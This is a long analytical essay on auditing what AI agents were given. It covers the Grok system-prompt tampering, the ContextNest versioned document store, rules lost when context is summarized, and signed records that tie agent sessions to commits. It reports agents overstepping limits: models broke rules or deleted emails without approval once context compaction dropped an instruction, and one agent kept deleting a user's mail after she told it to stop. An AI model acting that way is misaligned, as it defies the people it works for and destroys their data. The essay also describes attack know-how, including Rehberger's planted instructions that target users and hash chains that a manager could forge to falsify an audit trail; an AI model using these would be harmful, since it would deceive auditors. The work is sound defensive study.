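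Someone deleted Grok's replies, but Golbeck's account to the Associated Press the next day shows that the reply existed. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that its journalists also got similar answers from several accounts. Golbeck argued that chatbot answers normally vary, so nearly identical points in reply to unrelated questions meant that someone had "hard-coded" them. The similarity is good evidence of a common cause, but a line in the system prompt, a document added to every conversation or a change to the model could each have produced it. A statistical test of whether a given prompt was in use would need a candidate text, and xAI never released one.

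A possible text of the changed instructions appeared in a Grok reply, which presented it as a "verbatim" quotation from the system prompt and included an order to accept the "white genocide" narrative. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci shared the exchange, and Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reported it with a warning that chatbots often make up convincing text. Grok's replies were also citing news reports and users' posts as evidence of tampering, so it could have pieced together the supposed prompt from those. By Thursday morning, its replies to CNBC denied that anyone had programmed it to endorse harmful ideas. The supposed order also doesn't fit well with the reply Golbeck received, which called the claim controversial instead of accepting it.

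A prompt extracted from a chatbot is more convincing if different requests produce the same text. Willison checked ChatGPT's "study mode" this way in July 2025 and got identical results. One shared conversation with Grok is much weaker evidence.

The best evidence is xAI's own statement. The company had access to the system and its admission was embarrassing, although blaming an unauthorized change is less embarrassing than admitting to an order from management. The statement confirms that someone had altered the X bot's prompt before Golbeck's test, but it doesn't include the altered text or the time of the repair. The start time is also slightly uncertain, because xAI gave it as 3:15 a.m. PST and California is on daylight time in May. Read literally, that was 4:15 a.m. in California. The difference doesn't affect a test later in the day, but it would matter for a reply posted at 3:40.

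The GitHub repository doesn't contain the altered prompt that Grok received on 14 May, because xAI opened the repository on 15 May, after reversing the change. It may show roughly which prompt the company had approved. Outsiders know only the subject of the altered prompt. That prompt very probably affected Grok's reply to Golbeck, because the timing of the strange answers closely matched the change and its reversal.

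A logged digest of the prompt, anchored outside xAI at the time, would have let Golbeck check any text that xAI released later.

### How much to publish

Companies have reasons to keep prompts private. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) describes system prompts as a product's "secret sauce", which competitors could copy. Knowing a prompt's layout can also help attackers. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 that because Grok's prompt included the user's name and location, a planted instruction could target one person or everyone in one country. Companies also shouldn't publish prompts that contain a user's name, location and earlier conversations, because that would expose the user's private information.

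The commercial argument for keeping prompts secret is the weakest, because users can often extract them. The privacy argument applies only to text about the user, which a company can leave out when it publishes its prompt template. The security argument is harder to dismiss, but a system isn't very safe if its safety depends on keeping the prompt secret.

The main evidence for publishing prompts comes from February 2025, when people outside xAI read a bad instruction and xAI removed it. Babuschkin wrote at the time, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", and argued that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. In July, people who trusted the published files blamed a line that xAI's own investigation did not, which shows that partial publication can mislead readers.

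A reasonable compromise would be for developers to publish every standing instruction, including those that code adds later, and the tool descriptions. For any text they have to withhold, they could publish a digest made with a secret value, so that a regulator can check the text later. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a simpler approach, in which Measure 7.1 has signatories include the system prompt in a report on each model. That gives regulators a text to start from, but a change that lasts only a few hours, like the one in May, could easily begin and end between two versions of the report.

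## ContextNest: a versioned store of documents for agents

Besides a system prompt, a company's agents may read hundreds of policies, manuals and price lists from a document store, where old versions are often stored alongside current ones. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a store that keeps the versions apart and records which one an agent read. The paper discloses that Sulpovar has a financial interest in PromptOwl, the company that develops the software. Anyone may implement the specification, and the code is open source.

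The paper opens with an invented procurement agent that approves a vendor under an old version of the company's risk-threshold policy. Six months later an auditor objects, because the company had revised the threshold a year before the approval. The search index contained both versions and didn't mark either as current. The old version matched the agent's query well, and no log shows which version the agent read.

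Unlike the stale store in the refund case, this store had received the new policy, but the search still returned the old one.

### Six properties

Sulpovar and colleagues list six properties that a well-governed store should have:

- provenance: every version comes with its author and the dates of its creation and last edit
- version identity: a document's versions have a fixed order, and each log entry points to exactly one of them
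- integrity: a check exposes any change to a version after publication
- deterministic selection: the same query, at the same point in the store's history, always returns the same documents
- traceability: for every output of the model, the log identifies exactly the versions that informed it
- temporal consistency: anyone can rebuild the store as it stood at an earlier point, down to the last byte

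They argue that ordinary retrieval provides none of these by itself, though a company can add them with other software. Traceability is much harder to add than the rest, because a document store has no access to the model's output.

### Approval by a second person

In ContextNest, each document is a text file with a header that gives its title, author, version and status (draft or published). An agent's query normally returns only published documents. A store can run in "governed" mode, in which every new document starts as a draft and only a reviewer other than its author can publish it. The company can appoint reviewers for one document, a folder, a subject tag or the whole store.

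Governed mode is off by default, so a new document goes live as soon as somebody creates it. Sulpovar and colleagues consider this suitable for personal stores and prototypes.

PromptOwl has since changed how its software handles approval. In April 2026 its *Context Nest* page on GitHub listed tools that let an agent create or edit a document and automatically published the result. By November the company had added a review step, on by default in new stores, that holds such changes for a person to review. An agent can still skip this step by adding "publish: true" to its request, and it can also approve a held change or switch the step off. PromptOwl writes that the step guards against "unintended publishes, not a hostile agent". An auditor who finds a policy marked as published therefore has to check which settings applied that day before concluding that a second person read it.

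Publication also determines which version counts as current. As the paper describes it, the header has no field for a policy's effective date. If the shop published its 14-day refund policy early, the agent would apply it early. If nobody published it, the agent would keep receiving version 3, with valid hashes and a complete trace. ContextNest can show that version 3 was the latest published version, but the shop would need other evidence of which policy was in force.

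### A chain of two versions

Each document has its own hash chain. With shorter names than the paper's, the formula is

H_n = SHA256(H_{n−1} : C_n : n : editor_n : time_n)

C_n is the digest of the version's content, n is the version number, and the colons are separators. Version 1 has no predecessor, so the fixed text "contextnest:genesis:v1" takes the place of the previous hash.

Suppose Ana writes the first vendor policy on 8 January 2024, with a limit of 70, and Ben lowers the limit to 50 on 3 March 2025. The software makes four calculations:

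1. C_1 = SHA256("Approve vendors with a risk score up to 70.")
2. H_1 = SHA256("contextnest:genesis:v1" : C_1 : 1 : Ana : 8 January 2024)
3. C_2 = SHA256("replace 70 with 50")
4. H_2 = SHA256(H_1 : C_2 : 2 : Ben : 3 March 2025)

The third line looks different because the store saves space by keeping full copies of only version 1 and every tenth version. For the others, it keeps the changes from the previous version, and the digest covers those changes.

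As in the shop's log, anyone who backdates version 1 also has to recalculate every later hash. The newest version has less protection because no later version depends on its hash, H_2. Say the agent approved a vendor with a score of 60, and the procurement manager wants the approval to look right. The manager changes Ben's edit to "replace 70 with 65" and recalculates C_2 and then H_2, and both entries pass the check.

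The hash formula includes the editor's name but not the approver's. Sulpovar and colleagues write that approvals are entries in the same history and have the same protection, but they don't show how the approver's name gets into the hash.

### Checkpoints and pinned addresses

A document's own chain doesn't show which versions of other documents were current at the same time. The store therefore creates a *checkpoint* whenever someone publishes anything. A checkpoint is a numbered entry that lists every published document with its version and its latest chain hash. It also has a hash of its own that links it to the checkpoint before. With one more document in the store, the first three checkpoints might look like this:

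| Checkpoint | What somebody published | Vendor policy | Travel policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor policy, version 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | Travel policy, version 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Vendor policy, version 2 | 2 | 1 |

Every document has an address. The plain address contextnest://vendor-policy returns the latest published version, so the result changes over time. Adding "@2" pins the address to checkpoint 2 (not version 2), where it always returns version 1 of the vendor policy. An address can also point to one section of a long handbook, so the agent doesn't have to load all of it.

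An auditor can rebuild the whole store as it stood at any checkpoint. The software loads the list, reconstructs each version from the nearest full copy and the changes since, and compares the chain hashes.

Checkpoints also make the procurement manager's job a little harder. The new H_2 doesn't match the one in checkpoint 3, so the manager has to recalculate that checkpoint and every later one.

### The trace and the copies of live data

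When an agent reads a document through ContextNest, the software writes a trace entry with the document's address, version, author and last edit, the current checkpoint, and the time of access. In the procurement case, the entry would have shown version 1 of the vendor policy and a checkpoint no earlier than 3. Since checkpoint 3 already lists version 2, the auditor would see that the agent had read an outdated policy.

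For information that changes too fast to keep as a document, the store holds instructions, such as which calls to make to a ticketing system, and the agent carries them out. The trace also lists the tools and server the agent used and a digest of the result, but the store doesn't keep the result. If a vendor's credit rating came from an outside service, the auditor would have the rating's digest but not the rating itself.

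The specification addresses this by keeping a *staged* copy of the result, with its own hash chain. Other sessions don't receive the copy unless they request it. A reviewer can turn it into a permanent document or exempt it from deletion. Otherwise the store deletes it after a set time, 30 days by default, and keeps only its hash.

According to Sulpovar and colleagues, the auditor in their procurement example can then reconstruct exactly what the agent saw six months earlier. Under the default setting, however, the copy would have been deleted five months before the audit. To keep it, the company would have needed to set a longer retention period from the start, or a reviewer would have needed to foresee the dispute. Staging was also still only planned in June 2026, and the reference software didn't include it.

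### Thirty questions about outdated facts

The paper's first main experiment reproduces the procurement failure on a small scale. Sulpovar and colleagues took an invented store of engineering documents and wrote outdated versions of six of them. Each outdated version contradicted the current one on five facts, such as a numerical threshold or the name of a tool. With one question per fact, there were 30 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them from the documents it received, and Claude Opus 4.7 marked the answers against a list of required facts.

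They compared ContextNest's own method, which selects published documents by type and subject tag, with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. The keyword search ran once over a store that included the outdated versions and once over current documents only. Sulpovar and colleagues report pass rates of 97%, 93% and 90%, which correspond to these counts:

| Method | Correct answers | Average input tokens |
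|---|---|---|
| Tags, current documents only | 29 of 30 | 215 |
| Keyword search, with outdated documents | 28 of 30 | 655 |
| Keyword search, current documents only | 27 of 30 | 725 |

Tags were more accurate and cost less, but the methods' accuracy differed by only one or two questions. In the comparison most favourable to tags, they got two questions right that the clean keyword search got wrong, and got none wrong that it got right. This could easily be chance, since two coin tosses land on the same side half the time.

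The keyword search scored 28 with outdated documents included and 27 with them removed. If outdated documents were the main problem, removing them should have raised the score. The drop is probably chance, but the totals provide no evidence that outdated documents did any harm.

When a question asked which error format the company's APIs use, the keyword search found the archived standard, and the model confidently described the abandoned format. When another asked what counts as a "SEV1" incident, both keyword searches returned three unrelated documents, and the model correctly replied that they didn't contain the answer. The keyword search over the mixed store got only two questions wrong, and these seem to be the two. If so, the test produced only one outdated answer, although it was designed to provoke them.

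One such answer shows that the failure can happen, and a single wrong risk threshold can be expensive. But the experiment gives little idea of how often the failure happens in a real company.

The comparison also favours tags. For the SEV1 question, the tag search used "runbook" and "incident", which lead to the right document, while the keyword search had only the wording of the question. Choosing the tags is a large part of finding the document, and in a live system a person or a model would have to choose them and would sometimes choose badly.

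The saving in tokens probably has a simple explanation too, since the keyword search always returned three documents, which take about three times as many tokens as the single document that a precise set of tags often returns. Limiting the keyword search to its top result would have made a fairer comparison of token use. The larger experiment that Sulpovar and colleagues have planned uses three, five and ten results, so it won't include that comparison either.

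In an earlier run with ten questions and no outdated documents, 8 answers were right with tags and 9 with keyword search, and tags again used about a third as many tokens. Sulpovar and colleagues warn against reading too much into any of these numbers, because the store was artificial, every question in the 30-question test targeted a contradiction, and a single model marked the answers.

### Repeating the same search

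The second main experiment tests whether a search returns the same documents each time. Many retrieval systems represent the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and look for documents whose embeddings are close to the question's. Comparing the question with every document is slow in a large store, so these systems often use an index that checks only the most promising part. Which documents the search finds can then depend on how the index was built.

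Sulpovar and colleagues generated 1,060 documents from ten templates, each filled in for 106 invented services. They wrote 50 questions, ran each one 20 times with every method, and compared the lists of documents returned. Tags and keyword search returned the same documents every time. Embedding search varied on 40 of the 50 questions.

They measured the variation by dividing the number of documents two lists share by the number of distinct documents across the two lists. Two lists of three documents that share two score 2/4, or 0.5. Embedding search averaged 0.611 over all questions, and the worst question scored 0.210.

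These numbers depend heavily on the experiment's design. After every five repetitions, the researchers rebuilt the index with the documents in a new random order, and they rotated among the resulting indexes. They also used a low search setting, which makes searches faster but less thorough. Real systems also rebuild their indexes and trade accuracy for speed, so neither choice is unreasonable. But the 20 repetitions were spread across different indexes, and the paper doesn't report a test in which one index answered the same question repeatedly.

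Rebuilding the index could explain all of the variation on the lowest-scoring question, which scored 0.21. Twenty repetitions make 190 pairs. If four indexes were used for five repetitions each, 40 of those pairs came from the same index. If each index returned the same documents every time, and no two indexes returned any document in common, the average score would be 40/190, or 0.21.

The documents may also have increased the variation. Because the store had 106 near-identical guides to undoing a software release, many of them could be candidates for the three places in a list. The experiment compared only the lists and didn't measure how often the right document was missing or whether the model's answers changed.

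The result gives auditors a good reason not to rerun an embedding search months later and treat its results as what the agent received. But an auditor who has a log of the documents returned doesn't need to repeat the search, so it seems too strong to call repeatable selection a precondition for reconstructing an agent's inputs, as Sulpovar and colleagues do. ContextNest can itself keep such a log. If a company connects an outside embedding search to the store, the trace records which documents the search returned, with their hashes. Keyword search, which many companies already have, was also as repeatable as selection by tags.

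### Who can rewrite the store

Sulpovar and colleagues planned a test of tamper detection but hadn't run it by June 2026. It covers six attacks: a silent edit, a changed author, a backdated entry, reordered versions, a forged checkpoint, and a coordinated edit to the histories of two documents. They expect the software to detect every instance of the first five "by construction".

That expectation is right only if the attacker doesn't change the stored hashes. The paper's threat model describes an attacker who can read and write everything in the store, including the version histories. The paper argues that the chain defeats this attacker because changing one version invalidates every hash from that version on. But the procurement manager, who has the same access, recalculated the hashes. SHA-256 uses no secret, so anyone can produce a valid chain for a false history. The paper acknowledges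 in its limitations section that someone with write access "can modify both content and hashes".

Checkpoints do little to change this. To change one policy, the manager needs to rewrite only that policy's history and the checkpoints from then on, although Sulpovar and colleagues write that a forger would have to rewrite the history of every document in a checkpoint. The software also has a command that rebuilds the checkpoint log from the document histories, in case the log is lost. If the manager ran it on a falsified history, it would presumably produce a matching log.

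A signature or an outside anchor would help, but the specification, as the paper presents it, has neither. Neither appears in PromptOwl's feature list from November, which does include optional encryption of the documents and their histories. Encryption should stop an intruder who has the disk but not the key, though not a manager who has both.

The missing anchor would be easy to add. The latest checkpoint hash depends on the version and chain hash of every published document, so the company could send its auditor that one value every evening. The trace would need an anchor too, because a manager who can rewrite policies can probably also rewrite the record of who read them.

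Even without an anchor, the chain helps catch mistakes. The documents are ordinary text files, and somebody will eventually edit one without creating a new version. Checking the chain reveals the change, and PromptOwl's software can hold the changed file as a suggestion until someone approves or rejects it.

The software also has legitimate ways to remove a text. Its "forget" command, for requests under data protection law, erases the content of every version but keeps the hashes, so the check still passes. A successful check doesn't mean anyone can still read the old policy. The "delete" command removes a document and its history. It also logs the deletion, unless the user adds an option to leave no record. Agents have the same option in their own delete tool.

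### From the store to the model

Even an accurate and complete trace records only what the store returned. Sulpovar and colleagues define traceability as identifying "exactly" the context behind an output, which an access log can't establish. In the refund case, the trace can't show whether the agent broke the rule or the text was cut, and neither can any other log of what retrieval returned.

An agent might read the vendor policy at nine in the morning and approve a vendor at three, in the same session. If Ben publishes the lower limit at noon, the trace correctly shows that the agent read version 1 when it was current, but not that the agent was still using that text at three. The entry also has no field for the decision that followed, so the auditor has to match it to the decision by session and time. PromptOwl lets the calling software add the agent's name and a session number, but nothing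 verifies these details and no hash chain covers them.

Agents can also get a document's text without creating a trace. A program can open the files directly from the disk. PromptOwl also offers two ways to install a skill, its name for a written procedure, in a coding agent such as Claude Code. The default installs a short pointer, and the agent fetches the current text from the store each time. The alternative installs a full copy for offline use. PromptOwl warns that this copy "will drift as the node changes, silently", so the agent may keep following rules that the company has replaced. The store would then contain the new rules and no trace of anybody reading the old ones.

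A company that wants to rely on the trace should therefore block direct access to the files and have agents fetch a policy again before each important decision. The trace would then be good evidence that the right version reached the harness shortly before the agent acted. To show what went into the prompt, the company still needs a digest of the text the harness sent.

### What commercial services log

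Many companies will get retrieval from a large AI provider instead of building their own store. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, compares the logging that four providers offer, based on their documentation as of 22 May 2026:

- Amazon's Bedrock Knowledge Bases returns a source address with each document it retrieves and tracks citations.
- Anthropic's Claude can attach citations to its answers, and developers can pass in search results with their sources marked.
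- OpenAI's web search and file search label what they retrieve with its source.
- Google's Vertex AI can retrieve from a company's own documents, Google Search or Google Maps, and generates citations.

None of the four cryptographically ties an answer to the documents behind it. The model writes the citations itself, so it may cite a document that had no effect on the answer or leave out one that did. Ansari rates this kind of logging as ready for use, meaning that providers already sell the basic function. He also assessed it against twelve combinations of attacker type and skill. He judged it partly effective against four and inadequate against two, and considered the other six not applicable.

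Google also offers a log of full requests and responses for other companies' models on Vertex AI, which is closer to what the procurement auditor needs. Google writes the log to a database table that the customer owns. Logging works only for requests sent to a specific region, not to the global service.

A source address also has the same weakness as the "refund-policy" entry in the shop's log, because it stays the same when the company overwrites the page. A company can fix this without new software by giving each version of a policy its own address, such as one ending in "vendor-policy-v2", and never reusing an old address. The provider's ordinary log of sources would then include the version.

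## When a policy drops out of the prompt before the agent acts

A ContextNest trace can show that the right version of a policy reached the harness. In a long task, the harness may then rebuild the prompt hundreds of times, choosing each time what to keep. *Ghost in the Context*, by Igor Santos-Grueiro of the International University of La Rioja, opens with an agent that maintains a software repository. Its standing rule is not to delete release artifacts (the finished files a project offers for download) unless a certain verification succeeds. Comments, test logs and planning notes pile up, and then someone asks the agent to finish the cleanup and report the result. The prompt for that step may omit the rule, even though the full history still contains it.

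### How a rule gets lost

A model's advertised context limit overstates the room available. The harness must first fit the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the latest request within that limit, and leave space for the answer. If the limit is 200,000 tokens, the fixed text takes 30,000 and the answer needs 20,000, then 150,000 remain. Santos-Grueiro measures *pressure* by dividing the amount of other material by the space left for it. A history of 300,000 tokens would give a pressure of 2.

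A harness can cut the oldest messages to make the history fit, which also removes the rule about artifacts. It can also have a model summarize the history, and "delete artifacts only if the verification succeeds" may become "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". An auditor who searches the prompt for "artifacts" would find that sentence and might conclude the rule was there, although the new wording allows deletions the rule forbids. Reordering can also do damage, because a rule about "this repository" may survive word for word but end up next to text about a different repository. Santos-Grueiro's evidence is weakest for this last failure.

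### Where the rule sits

Santos-Grueiro tested how much a policy's survival in the prompt depends on where the harness keeps it. The test used recorded sessions from two agent frameworks, with 90 customer-service tasks run in Microsoft's AutoGen and five programming tasks run in OpenHands. Across these sessions, the harness called the model 1,996 times for a reply or an action. For each call, Santos-Grueiro calculated whether the policy would have survived at different levels of pressure, first in protected system text and then in an early message.

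| How the framework shortens the history | Place of the policy | Pressure 0.5 | Pressure 1 | Pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | system text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | early message | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the start and the end | early message | 43% | 15% | 0% |
| AutoGen, message buffer | early message | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| OpenHands, drops old messages | system text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
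| OpenHands, drops old messages | early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarizes | early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The replay used only the recorded message lengths, so nobody wrote or read any summaries. The 0% for summarizing presumably means the calculation counted every summarized policy as weakened, and a good summary might have done better.

The pressure was also artificial. In the original sessions it never exceeded 0.044 with AutoGen or 0.113 with OpenHands, so nothing would have been dropped from the prompt. Santos-Grueiro calls the replay a controlled stress test and warns that it doesn't estimate how often policies are dropped in practice, or how often real applications keep them in early messages.

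### Stopping when the rules don't fit

*Ghost in the Context* addresses this by having the harness insert the exact text of every applicable policy at each step and check that the whole set fits before calling the model. If it doesn't fit, the harness stops, and can then split the task, request more space or pass the decision to a person.

Santos-Grueiro tested this on 48 cases where space was limited. A harness that inserted as many applicable policies as would fit went ahead with an incomplete set in 25 of them. Adding some space reduced this to 20. With the check, the number fell to 0 because the harness stopped in all 25 cases.

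That result is true almost by definition, since a harness that stops whenever a policy is missing can't continue without one. The unnecessary stops are more informative. A harness that required every policy in the prompt, relevant or not, stopped in all 48 cases, including 23 in which the relevant policies would have fitted. Choosing the applicable policies correctly therefore matters a great deal, and the experiment assumed that this had been done.

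Santos-Grueiro also describes a fuller design, ControlCapsule, but reports that it showed no measured advantage over the simple check. Its *manifest* would still help an auditor. The harness writes one at every step, listing the policies that applied, the policies visible in the prompt and their digests. If a policy is in the first list but not the second, the harness lost it. A single manifest entry would have been enough to identify the third refund history, in which the harness cut version 4.

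### Do agents break the rules they lose?

A missing rule does no harm if the agent behaves well anyway. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 trials with five models and found no unsafe actions, but the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of the trials, and the tool descriptions contained hints of it in all 90. Even if a missing policy led to a violation one time in seven, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 20 trials.

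Two other experiments found many violations. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, a long run of harmless work and then a request that broke the rule. No model complied with the request while the rule was in view, but after one round of summarizing, they complied in 30% of runs. Across runs with a summary, including some with planted text meant to push the rule out, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

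In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was summarized, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. In the other 75, where the instruction was lost, it did so in 28 (37%), very close to Chen's figure.

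Chen's result probably differs from Santos-Grueiro's because the final requests differed. Chen's agents received direct requests to do something the lost rule forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer, and often only that rule gave them a reason to refuse. Santos-Grueiro's agents received a neutral request to complete the task, and could do so safely. The kind of rule matters too. In Chen's tests, summarizing raised violations of general safety norms by only 6 percentage points, since models tend to refuse those requests anyway, but it raised violations of ordinary company rules, which would include a 14-day refund limit, by 50 points.

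Chen also varied where the rule was placed. When it was in the system message, it stayed in the prompt and violations did not rise. Violations rose by 33 to 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, a memory or a tool result, all of which could drop out. This agrees with the replay in *Ghost in the Context*.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate for real sessions. It examined 44 coding sessions in which a harness had summarized the history, and identified 269 instructions that users had given before the summary. The next summary omitted 19% of them, including 6% of the instructions about what to build and more than a third of those about how to work or what to leave alone. The rule about release artifacts belongs to the latter group. The study did not measure whether the agents later broke the missing instructions.

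They also gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules and the tenth was missing about two, even though the model was explicitly asked to keep constraints. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely reappears.

Wang and colleagues modelled their email experiment on a real incident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them and continued after she told it to stop. Willison quotes her explanation that her inbox was so large it triggered summarizing, and that the agent then "lost my original instruction". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had earlier removed every "be proactive"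 instruction she could find, but might have missed one. A saved copy of the model-visible prompt would have shown whether her instruction was gone and whether a "be proactive" line remained.

### Recording each change to the context

A saved prompt shows that a rule is missing, but not where it went. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, want the harness to write a record every time it moves or rewrites text. Each record gives the step, the session, the time and who or what acted, and belongs to a hash chain. For every piece of text that goes in or comes out, it contains an identifier, a digest and two labels, one for how far the harness trusts the source and one for how confidential the text is. The rest depends on what the harness is doing:

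| Operation | What the harness also records |
|---|---|
| Assembling the context | digests of rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories; which rules a program enforces; why it admitted each memory |
| Summarizing | which identifiers and user constraints the summary kept or dropped; a pointer to the full transcript, with its digest |
| Writing to memory | the source of the new entry; how much authority it should carry; the result of any verification; who wrote it |

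With invented step numbers and identifiers, the records for the lost rule about release artifacts might run as follows:

1. At step 2 the rule arrives. The harness records it as text T2, labels it as coming from a trusted user and adds it to a list of constraints to preserve.
2. At step 40 a huge test log fills the context. The harness has the model summarize T1 to T39, and records the summary as S1 with the note "constraint T2: missing".
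3. At step 41 the harness assembles a new prompt. The record lists the system prompt, the tool descriptions and S1, but not T2.
4. At step 42 the agent saves "clean up artifacts when appropriate" to memory. The record names S1 as the source.
5. At step 43 the agent deletes the artifacts. The record names the tool, its arguments, any approval, and S1 among the inputs.

An auditor can trace the deletion back to step 40. If the agent deletes something else next week because of the saved memory, the auditor can trace that deletion from the new session back to the same step. In Shah and Kathrotia's full design, the deletion should never happen, because the harness blocks or repairs the summary as soon as the check fails.

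This check is the weak point. A program can easily test whether a file name survived a summary, but a rule may survive in different words, so the harness needs a model to judge whether the rule is still there. It also needs a model to identify the rule at step 2. If that model doesn't classify T2 as a constraint, nothing will report it missing later, though the auditor can still find it in the transcript. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor of this kind, which preserved over 90% of constraints in their three main settings, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average.

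Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 artificial sessions, half of them with planted faults. The records were enough to identify the faulty step in 98% of the faulty sessions, compared with 11% for logs in the OpenTelemetry style and 17% for logs of tool calls alone. The planted faults were of the kinds that the records are designed to expose, so the figure would probably be lower with live agents. A record for a summary takes only about 530 bytes and a tenth of a millisecond, not counting the extra model call.

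The design assumes an honest harness. It also records only which texts were available when the agent acted, so it can't establish whether S1 played any part in the deletion.

### Text supplied and text used

Many AI systems cite documents in their answers, and readers may take a citation as evidence that the system used the document. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested whether six fairly small open models did so. The researchers asked 800 factual questions and supplied five retrieved passages with each. When an answer and its passages shared a number, such as a date, they replaced that number throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, while one that repeated the old number had answered from what it learned in training.

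In one case, the passages had been edited to date the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model still wrote 1037 and cited two passages that no longer contained that date. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory in this sense. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of these claims, about as often as to claims that came from the passages.

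Abbas and colleagues also asked the questions without the passages. The models still produced the original value for 33% to 84% of the claims classed as memorized. They also produced it for 10% to 60% of the claims on which they had followed the passages, so a model that can produce an answer unaided may still follow the document. One model could produce 220 of the original values without a passage, yet it had followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

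The method has some clear limits:

- It covers only claims with a number in them, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model is likely to have.
- The result depends on how believable the false number is. When the researchers moved dates by two to five years, one model answered from memory 4.6% of the time. When they moved dates by more than a century, it did so 16.3% of the time, and rejecting an absurd date is good judgement.
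- They had to discard 19% to 24% of the cases because the answers didn't clearly contain one number or the other.

A model can't have memorized an invented shop's new refund policy, but it might approve a refund after 20 days regardless of the prompt, because 30-day return periods are common. An investigator with the saved prompt could change "14 days" to "30 days" and run both versions many times. If the agent approved the refund equally often with each, the number probably had little influence. As with the tests of Grok's old prompts, this would show only a tendency, and the original decision could still have been an exception.

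*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that needs less computation because it never reruns the model. The software, developed at Lenovo, uses embeddings to find the passage in the context documents most similar to each sentence of an answer. The more similar the passage, the more of the sentence the software attributes to that passage. It attributes the rest to the model's own knowledge. In one session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

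These percentages measure how closely the answer resembles each source, so if a model answers from memory and a retrieved page happens to agree, the software will credit the page. Abbas and colleagues found a similar weakness in programs that check whether a cited passage supports a claim. Those programs did no better than chance at spotting answers from memory. LMLineage also can't detect the effect of a lost rule, because no sentence in the answer will resemble a text that was missing from the prompt.

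The evidence for its accuracy is also thin. Hou and colleagues labelled 71 Chinese sentences from one model's answers, with help from another model. They then scored three other models' answers to the same questions against those labels. The software identified the right type of source (the user, a web page or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, and for 55% to 63% in longer sessions. It should still save an investigator time. In a demonstration, it traced a destructive command to a poisoned web page, which an investigator could then read to judge whether it caused the command.

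### What a saved prompt can settle

If the harness saves the exact prompt after trimming it for the last time, an investigator can see which policy it contained, as well as the policy's wording and position, but not which policy was in force. Finding that the policy was missing is more conclusive than finding that it was present, because the model could not have applied a text it didn't have, but the agent may still have ignored a policy that was there. In one of Santos-Grueiro's side experiments, three small models proposed unsafe actions in 29 of 84 runs with the exact policy in the prompt.

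Even the exact prompt can be an incomplete record of what influenced an agent's decision. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a model server kept its internal working state after the harness had abandoned a line of work. In 25 of 63 cases, that leftover state changed a later decision, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. They expect this problem mainly with servers that keep a session open between calls.

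Some prompts also contain parts that nobody at the shop can read. OpenAI can summarize long conversations on its own servers and return the summary as an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable". According to documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, one version of this service keeps users' messages word for word but replaces earlier answers, tool calls and tool results with the encrypted item. If the refund policy arrived as a tool result, the shop could log everything it sent and still not know whether the encrypted item contained the policy. The shop could avoid this problem by inserting the policy again, in readable text, before each refund decision.

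## Tying reviewed policies and skills to a finished piece of work

A saved prompt covers one step of an agent's work, but an investigation usually starts from a result. In a software company, that result is often a commit, a saved change to the code that several agent sessions may have contributed to. The commit records which lines changed and an author, but not which sessions produced the lines or which guidelines the agent had.

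Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose supplying this link with a signed statement they call Agentic Process Evidence. Software attached to the harness saves a log of every session. When somebody makes a commit, the software signs a statement listing the logs that belong to it. The paper describes the components of such a system but doesn't report them in operation. JFrog also sells related products. Its user guide page *Evidence Envelope* describes signed evidence files in Artifactory, JFrog's registry for software packages, and the paper's examples also keep their logs and policies there.

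### The statement and its envelope

The format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for recording how software was made. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields:

- the version of the format
- the *subject*, meaning the file or files that the statement is about, each with a digest
- the *predicate type*, a web address that identifies the kind of claims that follow
- the *predicate*, which contains the claims themselves

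Verifiers match the subject by digest alone, so the statement stays attached to one exact commit even if somebody moves the repository. If a developer amends the commit, even to fix a typo in its message, Git gives it a new identifier and the old statement no longer covers it. Kainan and Hershman therefore prefer to issue the statement once the commit reaches the company's main branch.

The statement is then encoded and placed in a signed *envelope*, along with a label for the content type and one or more signatures, each with the identifier of its key. Checking the signatures would reveal a change to the statement, but signing can't stop somebody from deleting it.

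### The example commit

The paper's main example is an invented commit from 8 April 2026 that limits how many orders a customer can send to an online service. Its statement contains the following:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | commit bf02510, with its address and digest |
| Session logs | three logs, each with an address and a digest |
| Harness and agent | Cursor 3.5.33, cursor-agent 1.0 |
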